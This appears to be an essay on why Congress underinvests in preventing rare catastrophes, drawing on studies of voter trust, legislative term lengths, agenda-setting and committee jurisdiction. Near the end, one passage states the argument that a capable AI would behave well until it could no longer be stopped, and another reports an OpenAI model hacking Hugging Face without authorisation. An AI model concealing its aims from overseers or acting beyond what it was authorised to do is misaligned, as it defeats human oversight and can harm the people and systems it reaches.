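1. In 100 terms, honest politicians propose 24 barriers and dishonest ones propose 20.
2. A voter who sees a proposal should therefore put the chance that the incumbent is honest at 24 in 44, or 55%.
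3. An unknown challenger has an 80% chance of being honest. A voter who wants an honest politician should choose the challenger, even though the town probably needs the barrier.
4. Honest incumbents who want another term foresee this and propose nothing. Dishonest ones who want another term also hold back.
5. Since nobody proposes anything, voters learn nothing about anyone's motives and have no reason to replace the incumbent. They know that the town sometimes goes without a barrier it needs, but they would still suspect anyone who proposed one.

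Gailmard and Patty reach the same result, in which voters are certain that incumbents underspend on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more. Disaster relief largely avoids this problem because anyone can see the damage and families know whether their cheques have arrived.

Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, describe another way elections can discourage investment. In their model, voters do not know how able a politician is and cannot observe policy choices. Incumbents therefore underinvest in costly policies with future benefits, such as prevention, to look more able before the election. In Gailmard and Patty's model, by contrast, voters see prevention but distrust it.

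Both models show that governments can underspend on prevention even when voters are neither foolish nor impatient, but neither shows that real elections work this way. Healy and Malhotra found no clear evidence that prevention loses votes, as they should have if voters regularly punished it. Their main estimate was slightly negative, but if the true effect were zero, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about one time in five.

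### Impatience or distrust?

People might oppose a policy with distant benefits because they would rather have the benefits now, or because they doubt the benefits will ever come. Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, tried to separate these explanations with an experiment in a nationally representative online survey of Americans. Respondents read a briefing about the financial strain on the federal pension system (Social Security) and a reform that would impose immediate costs on many people. Jacobs and Matthews randomly varied how soon the benefits would follow.

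Support fell as the benefits moved further into the future. Respondents with high trust in the government to use resources wisely showed no detectable preference for earlier benefits, while those with low trust were highly sensitive to the delay. This is evidence against impatience as the explanation, because impatient people should mind the wait even if they trust the government. The effect of timing was strongest when the briefing encouraged people to think about the short-term cost to themselves. In a later article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Jacobs and Matthews again attributed much of the bias towards the present to uncertainty about the long term.

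This fits Gailmard and Patty's suspicious voters better than impatient ones. But Jacobs and Matthews could not assign trust at random, so trusting people may differ from distrustful people in other ways. At least one later experiment found that trust did not affect how people weighed a delay. Pensions are also an easier case than disasters, because most workers expect to grow old, whereas a town that builds a flood barrier may never need it.

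### What people say they want

For *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans online and asked each to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness.

Bechtel and Mannino stress that this share is below half, but it is much higher than preparedness's share of actual spending. They report that from 1985 to 2010 the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3% of the total. People with no firm opinion may also give an answer close to an even split, so the result is better evidence that people don't oppose prevention than that they are enthusiastic about it.

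Bechtel and Mannino found no consistent evidence that people who have lived through a disaster want more preparation, whether they measured exposure by respondents' own accounts of the past ten years or by county records of injuries and damage. The most patient respondents allocated about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient. This difference is small, and *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that the standard questions about patience also reflect attitudes to risk.

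Information had a larger effect. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen group that more preparation could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, this group allocated $5.25 million more to preparedness than the group that wasn't told this, which allocated $44.4 million. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally. Telling people about the kinds of relief the government can provide made no difference, perhaps because they already had relief in mind.

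In another experiment, Bechtel and Mannino asked respondents about a dam that would save $20 million each time the river flooded, about once every ten years, and randomly varied the dam's cost. At $14 million, average support was 62.9 on a scale that ran up to 100. At $8 million, it was 1.7 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. At $2 million, one-seventh of the $14 million cost, support was still only 4.8 points higher than at $14 million.

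The strongest evidence that voters want disaster prevention comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after concern about Covid-19 had subsided. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention and 20% wanted it to prioritize relief. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government chose prevention, which counts against the view that distrust is the main obstacle. The 2023 respondents also put prevention first.

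Gilens and colleagues then described a hypothetical governor seeking re-election. Each respondent judged four versions of the governor: one who had raised spending on prevention and one who had not, and one who had raised spending on relief and one who had not. Those who raised spending had paid for it by increasing taxes and cutting other programmes. Raising spending on prevention brought 3.3 times as much extra support as raising spending on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely vote for" the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief. Healy and Malhotra found the reverse pattern in election returns.

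Survey respondents may say they favour prevention because it sounds responsible, and Gilens and colleagues tried to address this objection. Before distinguishing prevention from relief, they asked respondents to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief. Respondents also read nine arguments for prevention and ten for relief, and still favoured prevention afterwards.

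Ballot measures offer some evidence that voters support disaster prevention. Gilens and colleagues found eleven measures on natural disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all legislature-referred measures over a similar period. With only eleven cases, that is a difference of less than one measure, and some of the votes followed recent disasters. The best example is a 2006 California measure that provided $4.1 billion for flood control and passed with 64% of the vote. Healy and Malhotra report that it won 67% in Los Angeles County, though most of the money was for works elsewhere. Its supporters had reminded voters of Hurricane Katrina, but Californians still voted to pay for other people's protection before a flood came.

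Survey respondents faced an easier choice than real voters do. Gilens and colleagues told them that disaster prevention is "when government spends ahead to prevent a future disaster". That wording implies that the spending works, which Gailmard and Patty's voters cannot know. Gilens and colleagues also told respondents what the governor had done, while real voters have to find out for themselves. They acknowledge this second difference, and say that their result holds when prevention and relief are equally easy to observe.

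### What politicians believe about voters

Politicians could also be misjudging the public. Gilens and colleagues describe *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022), which studied both the public and state legislators. Members of the public learned how much their state spent on preparedness and relief, how this compared with the national average, and how much damage disasters had done there. On average, they wanted their state to spend about six times as much on each. Legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness, and gave more weight to public support for relief.

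The demand for six times the spending shows only support for disaster spending in general, because a state that multiplied both budgets by six would keep the same balance between them. The finding about legislators is more useful, though it concerns state legislatures rather than Congress.

Gilens and colleagues cite two further studies of elected officials. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) found that local politicians in Canada were more willing to support long-term investments if they thought voters looked beyond the short term. This is only a correlation, and politicians who like long-term projects may persuade themselves that voters do too. Mullin and Hansen (2022) told a randomly chosen group of local officials that a local newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase.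 News coverage can therefore affect politicians before any votes are cast.

### Where the fault lies

Voters' preferences are the least convincing explanation for the neglect of prevention. Most people say they favour prevention and some have voted to pay for it, while the main evidence of indifference comes from elections in which voters may have known nothing about the spending. Voters still bear some responsibility, although Gilens and colleagues place the problem with institutions instead. Healy and Malhotra found that relief spent on whole communities won no detectable votes, even though work such as clearing debris is easy to see. If people reward only money that they receive themselves, better publicity for prevention would not be enough, because projects such as levees do not pay individuals directly.

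What voters can see, and how far they can trust it, explains more of the evidence than politicians' misjudgments of public opinion do. It accounts for the gap between the surveys and the election returns, and for the effect of telling people about Hurricane Katrina. There is less evidence that politicians underestimate public support for prevention. Even a legislator who does may be right that prevention wins no votes, because people can approve of a policy without learning which politicians funded it.

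The surveys suggest that an incumbent could win votes just by advertising what she had spent on prevention, while Gailmard and Patty's argument implies that the advertisement would make voters suspicious. The most direct test would be to tell real voters what their own representative had spent and then count the votes, but none of these studies did that.

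## Do short terms make legislators short-sighted?

People who blame elections for the neglect of rare dangers often argue that politicians need results by the time voters judge them, and so give little weight to harm that will probably come later, if it comes at all. Even a voter who knew exactly what her representative had spent on preventing disasters would rarely see that spending tested before the next election.

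### The electoral horizon

The electoral horizon is the time until a legislator's next election. If a disaster has the same probability p every year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Within a two-year House term | Within a six-year Senate term | Within fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 47% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 39% |
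| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4.9% |

A House member who votes against paying for protection from a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year has a 99.8% chance of reaching the next election without one. If she votes for the protection, the people who pay for it start paying at once. A six-year Senate term would lower her chance of avoiding the disaster only to 99.4%, and her term would have to last about 693 years for the chance to fall to 50%. Even if the danger were much higher, she would probably reach the next election without a disaster. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, spread evenly over the ten years, is about a 2% chance in a House term and a 6% chance in a Senate term.

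Longer terms matter more when a project costs a lot at the start and brings its benefits later. Suppose a sea wall costs $3 billion this year and prevents an expected $1 billion of damage in every later year. A politician who counts only what happens before the next election would reject it on a two-year term, in which it saves $1 billion, and accept it on a six-year term, in which it saves $5 billion. She would still need voters to give her credit for expected savings, which they cannot see. A longer term would not give her the same reason to support a programme that costs the same every year, such as keeping hospitals ready for an epidemic, because it adds years of costs as well as benefits.

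### Who pays and who benefits

Some obstacles would remain however long the terms were. Many of the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe would go to people who have not been born and so cannot vote. Foreigners cannot vote either, and if American taxpayers paid to reduce a worldwide risk equally for everyone, about 96% of the lives saved would be abroad.

The costs, on the other hand, may fall on a few people who know exactly what they stand to lose. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million a year each and would be worth $10 a year to each of 330 million Americans. The benefits would total $3.3 billion a year, more than three times the $1 billion cost. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend $10. Five companies can also organise more easily than 330 million people. According to Jacobs (2008),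 in *The Politics of When*, such groups can affect a politician's chances of re-election by mobilising voters, paying for campaigns and disrupting economic activity.

But organised groups can also make politicians less short-sighted. Jacobs points out that these groups have the staff to follow consequences that ordinary voters miss, and that for them the next election is "a purely arbitrary point in time". A business federation may care a great deal about a tax its members will pay in twenty years. Lobbying can give politicians a reason to deal with a distant problem before voters notice it, if the problem threatens a group that is already organised. A rare catastrophe threatens nearly everyone, so few groups have a special reason to lobby for preventing it.

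### Legislators who drew lots for their terms

Comparing legislators who serve long and short terms is usually misleading, because countries and chambers with different terms differ in many other ways. Argentina's return to democracy in December 1983 allowed a fairer comparison. Voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. Deputies normally serve four years, with half the seats up for election every two years, so half of the new deputies had to serve two-year terms. Each party's delegation from each province split into two groups without knowing which would get the longer term, and officials drew lots in public in January 1984 to decide.

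In *Term Length and Political Performance* (2008), Dal Bó and Rossi compared the two groups over the two years they served together. The deputies with four-year terms did better on all six measures of performance the researchers could find. Their floor attendance was 3% higher, they signed 14–19% more committee bills, and they got about twice as many of their own bills passed. The differences in speeches and in bills introduced were less certain.

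Deputies with two-year terms attended 50.8% of committee meetings, according to *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who specialise in randomised trials. A four-year term raised attendance by 6.3 percentage points. It also raised effort by 0.21 standard deviations on an index combining the six measures. If scores follow a bell curve, the average four-year deputy worked harder than about 58% of the two-year deputies.

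Argentina held another lottery in 2001, when voters replaced the whole Senate and the new senators drew terms of two, four or six years. Dal Bó and Rossi had data on 65 of the 71 senators for the following two years. Senators with four- or six-year terms introduced 49% more bills than those with two-year terms. They also attended more and got more bills passed, but those differences could have been due to chance. Senators with six-year terms introduced 81% more bills than those with four-year terms and got 64% more passed.

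The comparison between six-year and four-year senators helps to separate the effect of term length from that of campaigning, because neither group was campaigning yet. Dal Bó and Rossi also looked for signs that campaigning had distracted the two-year deputies. If it had, the gap should have widened in their second year and been largest among deputies from provinces far from Buenos Aires. They found no clear sign of either pattern. Disappointment at drawing a short term also seems unlikely to explain the gap, which lasted well beyond the first few months.

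Dal Bó and Rossi conclude that legislators treat effort as an investment. Bills took an average of 327 days to pass after introduction, and only 25% of the deputies won re-election, so a deputy with a two-year term had little time to benefit from hard work. Deputies in safer positions on their party's list responded less to term length, as one would expect if they were counting on staying anyway. This makes the results harder to apply to the US House, where most incumbents who seek re-election win and a member in a safe seat may expect to serve for twenty years despite two-year terms.

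The closest American evidence comes from state senates. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, studied Arkansas, Illinois and Texas, which assign two-year and four-year terms by lottery after redrawing district boundaries. The table shows each group's averages for the two years after an election. A missed vote is a recorded vote on which the senator voted neither yes nor no.

| State and session | Missed votes, two-year term | Missed votes, four-year term | Bills introduced, two-year term | Bills introduced, four-year term |
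|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993 and 1995 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Texas, 2003 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 60.1 | 76.9 |
| Arkansas, 2003 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 20.6 | 30.7 |
| Illinois, 2003 | 11.1% | 10.7% | 80.0 | 67.6 |

Chance does not easily explain the differences in missed votes in Texas and in bills introduced in Arkansas. The difference in bills introduced in Texas in 2003 is more doubtful, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in eleven. Texas also provides a good check on the method, because its senators began work in January 1993 but did not draw lots for their terms until 25 March. Before the draw, those who would get two-year terms missed 2.1% of votes and the others missed 2.6%. After it, the figures were 4.5% and 2.7%.

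Illinois shows no clear effect on either measure. Titiunik suggests that senators there, most of whom work full time and have larger staffs, have time for both legislating and campaigning. Texas and Arkansas senators had to do most of their legislative work in a few months every other year. If Titiunik is right, term length may matter less in the US Congress, which is also a full-time legislature with a large staff, but this is a guess based on three states.

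Defenders of short terms say they keep politicians close to their voters. Titiunik tested this by ranking each state's senators from most liberal to most conservative by their votes, ranking their districts in a similar way, and measuring the gap between each senator and her district. Senators with two-year terms were no closer to their districts than those with four-year terms. In some states, the senators with two-year terms did have to raise more money. In Illinois, they raised an average of $238,800 in the last six months before the election, compared with $102,400 for those with four-year terms. But fundraising is unlikely to explain the missed votes in Texas, because the legislature had finished its regular session more than a year before the election.

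*Legislative behaviour absent re‐election incentives* (Titiunik and Feher, 2018) used the Arkansas lottery to study what happens when legislators cannot run again. Arkansas had limited its senators to eight years in office, so the draw also affected how many terms each could serve. Being unable to run again had no detectable effect on five measures of senators' output. If senators worked hard only to impress voters, those who could not run again should have done less. But the chamber has 35 members, and a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

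### Effort is not foresight

None of these studies measured whether longer terms make legislators care more about distant dangers. Dal Bó and Rossi, and Titiunik, counted meetings, votes and bills, whatever the subject. A deputy could use an extra committee meeting to plan for a pandemic or to get a bridge built in her province before the next election. The number of bills is a crude measure even of useful work, since one Argentine deputy introduced 123 and got one passed.

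The Argentine results do suggest that longer terms could help indirectly. Dal Bó and Rossi give the example of a legislator deciding whether to spend time learning about a border dispute that will be debated for several years. Learning enough about AI or engineered pathogens to write a good bill is a similar investment, and a legislator who expects to leave in two years has less reason to make it. Dal Bó and Rossi found, though, that longer terms helped experienced legislators as much as new ones, and they infer that expertise goes out of date or that legislators must keep learning new subjects.

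It is also risky to predict from these lotteries what would happen if a country lengthened every legislator's term. Titiunik notes that legislators react to one another, so lengthening terms for a whole chamber could have effects that do not appear when only half its members have longer terms.

### Are US senators more far-sighted than House members?

The framers of the US Constitution hoped that longer terms would encourage foresight. In the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that defended the Constitution in 1787 and 1788, they worried that representatives with very short terms would avoid necessary but unpopular measures and neglect policies with distant benefits. By this reasoning, a senator, who serves six years, should do more about rare catastrophes than a House member, who serves two.

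Neither Titiunik's results nor Dal Bó and Rossi's show that this has happened. Titiunik warns against inferring the effect of term length by comparing two chambers, because their members represent different districts and vote mostly on different bills. Senators and House members also have electorates of different sizes and work under different rules, so a more active Senate would not prove that longer terms were the cause. There are examples of attention to catastrophic risk from both chambers. Two senators proposed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, but the 2005 asteroid survey law is named after a House member, George E. Brown Jr.

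Comparing senators who are close to re-election with those who are not avoids some of these problems. According to Dal Bó and Rossi, several older studies found that senators voted differently as elections approached, and one found that they moved towards the political centre. A later re-examination of the data found no significant effect, and most scholars have since concluded that votes in Congress are largely independent of electoral pressure. The older comparisons are also imperfect, because senators elected in different years made different promises and have served for different lengths of time. A senator's position between left and right is a poor guide to how seriously she takes a 1-in-1,000 danger.

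### How politicians weigh time and risk

Politicians might also be short-sighted for reasons unrelated to the electoral calendar. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel a set of decision problems and compared their answers with those of people outside politics. More than 150 politicians completed the problem about risk, and more than 330 completed each of the others.

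Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians were at least as prone to common errors as the citizens who elect them, although political scientists often assume that politicians are more calculating. Politicians were more inclined than citizens to keep putting resources into a project because they had already spent a lot on it, and to choose a policy if the question presented it as the existing one. The wording of a risky choice strongly affected their answers. They also weighed the future against the present differently from citizens.

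Attachment to existing policy would make it harder to start a prevention programme but should protect one already running. Yet it did not protect the Hospital Preparedness Program from deep cuts. How a choice is worded may matter more. Psychologists have long found that people prefer a safe option when a question describes the outcomes as lives saved, and a gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths. Paying for prevention means accepting a definite cost to avoid a possible disaster, so a legislator who thinks of the cost as a loss may prefer to gamble that the disaster won't happen.

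These experiments cannot show that elections cause the differences. People who run for office may already think this way, or they may learn to after entering politics. Every politician in the study held elected office, so comparing them with citizens does not show what they would do with longer terms.

### When governments accept costs now for benefits later

In a model by the economist William Nordhaus, voters judge governments by past performance, so a perfect democracy "will make decisions biased against future generations". But Jacobs (2016) reports in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* that democracies vary substantially in how willing they are to invest in the future. They all hold elections, so elections alone cannot explain the difference.

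Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, argues that a policy with costs now and benefits later has to clear three hurdles.

1. Electoral risk. Voters have little attention to spare and may notice the costs without noticing the benefits. Politicians therefore need some protection from punishment, such as a weak opposition or a crisis that justifies the pain.
2. Prediction. The effects of long-term policies are complex, and politicians have to believe that the benefits will come.
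3. Institutional capacity. In his 2008 article, Jacobs explains that organised groups would rather shift a future burden onto somebody else than pay now to reduce it. Governments are more likely to invest when their political system prevents powerful groups from doing this.

His main cases are pension reforms in the United States and Britain. In the mid-1970s, the US Social Security system was close to running out of money, and actuaries forecast a much larger shortfall over the next 75 years. Democrats on the left wanted to put more of the cost on employers and the affluent. Business groups wanted gradual cuts to future pensions. Each side had enough allies in Congress to block the other, and both feared the consequences of doing nothing. In 1977 Congress raised the payroll taxes that workers and employers pay, in what was then the largest peacetime tax increase in American history. Its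 annual cost rose to more than 0.4% of national income within four years, and actuaries expected it to keep the system solvent for fifty years.

Congress did something similar in 1983, when the president was a Republican and each party controlled one chamber. The tax increases and benefit cuts cost more than half a per cent of national income a year until 1989. Business groups also won a gradual rise in the retirement age, but the reform mostly meant paying more right away to reduce the burden on later generations.

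In Britain in the mid-1980s, Margaret Thatcher was in a much stronger position, with a huge parliamentary majority and a divided opposition. Her government proposed to replace the state's earnings-related pension with private savings. This would have saved £26 billion a year by 2033, but many employers would have had to pay an extra 3 percentage points in payroll tax immediately. They objected because cutting the pensions of future retirees would also lower their future taxes, without requiring them to pay anything now. Trade unions and welfare groups opposed such cuts but could not block them. The 1986 reform consisted mainly of delayed benefit cuts, with only a small investment in private pensions.

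Congress made larger long-term investments than Thatcher did, even though she had less to fear from voters and every House member had to face them within two years. This suggests that fear of voters is not the main obstacle to foresight, and these cases are good evidence that elections do not rule it out. Jacobs still does not consider elections harmless. He regards protection from voters as necessary for long-term investment, but not sufficient.

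The American reforms were also less far-sighted than they may sound. The 1977 tax increase did not begin until 1979, after the next congressional elections. Both reforms followed emergencies in which the system might soon have failed to pay pensions, so Congress had an immediate problem as well as a distant one. Jacobs replies that an emergency explains why Congress acted but not why it chose to save for the future, since each side would have preferred to pass the burden to others. Jacobs's *Governing for the Long Term* also treats Canada's 1998 pension reform as a commitment to investment. Still, these are a handful of reforms in one policy area, and the forecasts behind the 1977 law proved wrong when a bad economy brought the system close to insolvency again by 1982.

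With a danger such as human extinction from AI, nobody could pass the harm to someone else, the way employers could pass the cost of pensions to future retirees. The owners of AI companies would die too, so on Jacobs's reasoning they should be willing to pay something to prevent it. But they would all have to believe that the danger was real, and each company might still hope that its competitors would pay for the precautions.

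Prediction is a much bigger obstacle for AI than it was for pensions. Actuaries can count the workers who will retire in thirty years, but experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause extinction. Jonathan Boston, a scholar of public policy, gives conditions similar to Jacobs's and adds that political leaders should generally agree that a policy will bring long-term benefits and is unlikely to fail. Proposals to restrict AI development are far from meeting that condition.

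The pension disputes also had a deadline. By 1977, every group thought doing nothing was the worst outcome, and because they could block each other, they had to compromise. When a danger has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, doing nothing looks acceptable every year, so groups that can block a bill have no need to compromise.

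## How does a risk win Congress's attention, and how long does it keep it?

Members of Congress have to decide that a danger deserves their time before they can bargain over it. Political scientists use the word "agenda" for the short list of problems a legislature is actively working on. Most problems are not on it, including many that members would call serious if asked.

### Why attention is scarce

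The House meets on roughly 150 days a year and the Senate on somewhat more. Time on the Senate floor is especially short. To end debate on a contested bill, senators must file a motion, wait two days to vote on it, and then allow up to thirty more hours of debate. Even a bill with the necessary 60 votes can take up most of a week.

Annual spending bills and the many laws that expire unless renewed fill much of Congress's calendar. A rare danger has no such deadline, and Congress doesn't always act even when there is one. In June 2026, a major surveillance law lapsed because Congress had repeatedly deadlocked over renewing it, according to Tech Policy Press (2026).

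Committees can cover more ground than the full chambers because many of them can meet at once. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) studied nearly 22,000 committee hearings held from 1971 to 2010, an average of about 550 a year. But members do not necessarily learn much from a hearing. Lewallen and colleagues found that the quality of the information committees obtained fell quickly on some issues and much less on others.

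### From ignored signals to sudden change

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner developed the most influential account of how legislatures divide their attention.

1. Signs of trouble reach Congress all the time from agencies, lobbyists, journalists and constituents. There are far more of them than members can follow.
2. Members handle most subjects by routine. They renew last year's policy with small adjustments and ignore signals too weak to force a bigger change.
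3. The problem keeps changing while the policy hardly does, so the gap between them widens.
4. A disaster, a new committee chair or a new way of describing the problem eventually makes the gap hard to ignore.
5. Attention then feeds on itself. One hearing leads to news coverage, which leads another committee to hold its own hearing. Members respond to years of neglected signals at once, and may go too far.
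6. Attention moves elsewhere, and routine protects the new policy as it protected the old one.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) call this disproportionate information processing. Punctuated equilibrium, a name borrowed from evolutionary biology, is the theory that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly.

Suppose, for illustration, that the right amount to spend on guarding against a disaster starts at $1 billion a year and rises by $1 billion every year. A legislature that kept pace would spend $55 billion over ten years. One that spent nothing for nine years and then caught up would spend $10 billion. Both would end the decade spending the right amount, but the second would have spent $45 billion less in total and left people unprotected for nine years. If the disaster is rare, it usually won't happen in those nine years, so the legislature will usually see no harm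 from waiting.

The main evidence for the theory is the pattern of changes in policy. If governments adjusted smoothly to many independent signals, yearly changes in spending should roughly follow a bell curve, with many moderate changes and very few huge ones. *Explaining Punctuations* plots changes across categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2009 and finds that most are tiny, with far more extreme changes than a bell curve would produce.

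Researchers measure this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Fourth powers make rare, large changes count heavily. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. In the invented example, the second legislature's ten yearly changes (nine of zero and one of $10 billion) have a kurtosis of about 8.

*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) compared fifteen sets of data, including budgets, other stages of policymaking, election results and stock market returns. All had a higher kurtosis than a bell curve, which means that extreme values were more common. Institutions that made action harder had more abrupt changes, an effect that Jones and colleagues call friction. A committee chair can call a hearing fairly easily, but a law needs the agreement of both chambers and usually the president,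 so attention should move sooner and more smoothly than law.

These results show that policy changes abruptly, but not that it changes at the wrong time or by the wrong amount. Some abrupt changes may be responses to abrupt events, as when a war creates a sudden need for military spending. Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) partly addressed this problem by comparing several institutions within each of three countries, the United States, Belgium and Denmark. All the institutions in a country faced the same events, yet changes were more abrupt in those that acted later in the policy process. This is good evidence that institutions add friction of their own. But the study didn't measure how much Congress should have spent on anything, so it can't establish that Congress under-weights a particular danger.

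The theory does fit much of the spending on pandemics and counter-terrorism, which jumped after a scare or an attack. It also suggests how routine budgeting can gradually shrink a programme. The Hospital Preparedness Program lost almost half its funding between fiscal 2004 and fiscal 2020, an average cut of just under 4% a year, which few members would notice.

### Why attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which the public takes up a problem and then drops it.

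1. The problem exists and experts worry about it, but most people pay no attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another problem is usually entering its second stage.
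5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though more than it did before the cycle began. The agencies and programmes created in the second stage often survive.

Congress's refusal to fund the $88.2 billion pandemic package in 2022 looks like the third or fourth stage. The cycle also implies that supporters of prevention have little time to create something lasting. The White House pandemic office was cheap enough for Congress to approve after enthusiasm for larger measures had gone.

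Downs thought the cycle was most likely when only a minority suffers from a problem, when its causes benefit many people or a powerful few, and when the problem is no longer exciting enough for the news. A rare catastrophe is an extreme case of the first condition, because in most years nobody suffers from it. But Downs expected concern about the environment to fade more slowly than concern about most other problems, partly because pollution threatened nearly everyone and people could blame a few companies for it. Both points apply to the extinction-risk argument, although superintelligence is not visible in the way pollution was.

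Downs based his description on a few American examples and did not measure how long the stages last or how often problems skip one. The description is useful as a warning about what may happen to a new concern, but it is a poor basis for predicting when it will happen.

### Which disasters lead to laws?

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied such events in *After Disaster* (1997) and *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), adds that they should be fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He calls them potential focusing events because many disasters that meet the definition change little.

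Birkland found that Congress's attention to a disaster depends both on the amount of damage and on whether an organised group is ready to explain the disaster and propose a remedy. The scientists and engineers who studied earthquakes formed such a group and pressed Congress for research and better building standards. Hurricanes did more frequent damage but had no comparable group for much of the period he studied, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

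The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is the standard example of an event that produced a law. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. The tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, television showed the dying seabirds, and the president signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The spill gave members a reason to settle a dispute they already understood. Congress also passed a major aviation security law within ten weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Earlier attacks and crashes had already led to years of proposals.

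The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 attracted just as much attention but produced less agreement. Opponents of nuclear power took it as proof that reactors were dangerous. Supporters replied that the safeguards had worked, because the reactor had released little radiation. When both sides are well organised, an event can give each of them new arguments without bringing Congress closer to passing a law.

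These case studies cover only a few kinds of disaster, and a remedy is easier to identify as "ready" after Congress has adopted it. But they suggest that people who worry about a rare catastrophe should draft legislation before one happens.

### When there are no small disasters to learn from

Many dangers come in a range of sizes. Suppose a disaster that kills at least a million people comes once in a thousand years, and that disasters a tenth as deadly are ten times as common. One that kills at least 100,000 would then come once a century, and one that kills at least 10,000 once a decade. A legislator with a thirty-year career could expect about three disasters that kill at least 10,000. She could learn from them that the danger is real, find out which defences fail and vote for better ones, without ever having to see the worst case.

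The theories of Jones and Baumgartner, Downs, and Birkland all rely on a shock that Congress survives. Nobody would survive human extinction, so Congress's attention to that risk would have to come from a near miss, a smaller accident of the same kind, or a warning that members find convincing without either.

Part of the dispute over how dangerous AI is concerns whether it will cause smaller accidents before a catastrophe. According to the extinction-risk argument, a sufficiently capable system would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. If so, there may be no smaller accidents. If AI systems instead fail often and clumsily while they are still weak, Congress could learn from those failures as it learned from oil spills. The hacking of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model in July 2026 is evidence for the second possibility, since people caught a system doing something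 its developers had not authorised. But a sceptic can argue, as supporters of nuclear power did after Three Mile Island, that people found the problem and dealt with it.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, warned in Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm from the most advanced systems. Whether he is right depends on how fast the harm arrives, and the two sides disagree about that.

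### When a subject belongs to many committees

A problem that gets onto the agenda still needs a committee to write the bill. Committee jurisdictions mostly cover older subjects such as agriculture, banking and the armed forces, and AI affects all of them. In the House, the Speaker sends a bill to one primary committee and can also send it to others with jurisdiction over parts of it. The Senate usually sends a bill to a single committee, though several may want it.

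The American Leadership in AI Act, a broad bill, was introduced on 27 April 2026, according to AIP's *American Leadership in AI Act of 2026* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 8516 (119th)* (2026) shows that it went to seven House committees, which cover science, agriculture, taxation, the legal system, energy and commerce, education and jobs, and the running of the government. Each committee may consider the parts within its jurisdiction, and its chair may want changes or have more urgent business.

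If each of the seven committees had a 90% chance of letting its part of the bill go forward, and they decided independently, the whole bill would have a 48% chance of getting through all seven. At 70% each, the chance would be 8%. Real committees don't decide independently, because party leaders can press all the chairs at once, set deadlines or bypass the committees. But leaders are also short of time, and must want the bill enough to spend time on it. Nobody appears to have measured how much divided jurisdiction has slowed AI bills.

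Homeland security shows how hard it is to consolidate jurisdiction that is split among committees. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. It urged Congress to have a single committee in each chamber oversee homeland security. Congress adopted many of the commission's other proposals but largely did not adopt this one, because a committee that gives up jurisdiction loses influence. In September 2026, members were disputing whether to create a select committee on AI.

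Divided jurisdiction can also help a new subject get attention. Baumgartner and Jones argue that people who fail to interest one institution can take their case to another. A warning about AI needs only one sympathetic committee chair to get a hearing, and there are many chairs to try. But divided jurisdiction makes it harder to pass a comprehensive law on AI. Legislators can instead attach a narrow measure to the annual defence bill, as supporters of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act did. In 2024, according to Roll Call, Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs used the House defence bill to propose that a human must take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

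### How much attention has AI received?

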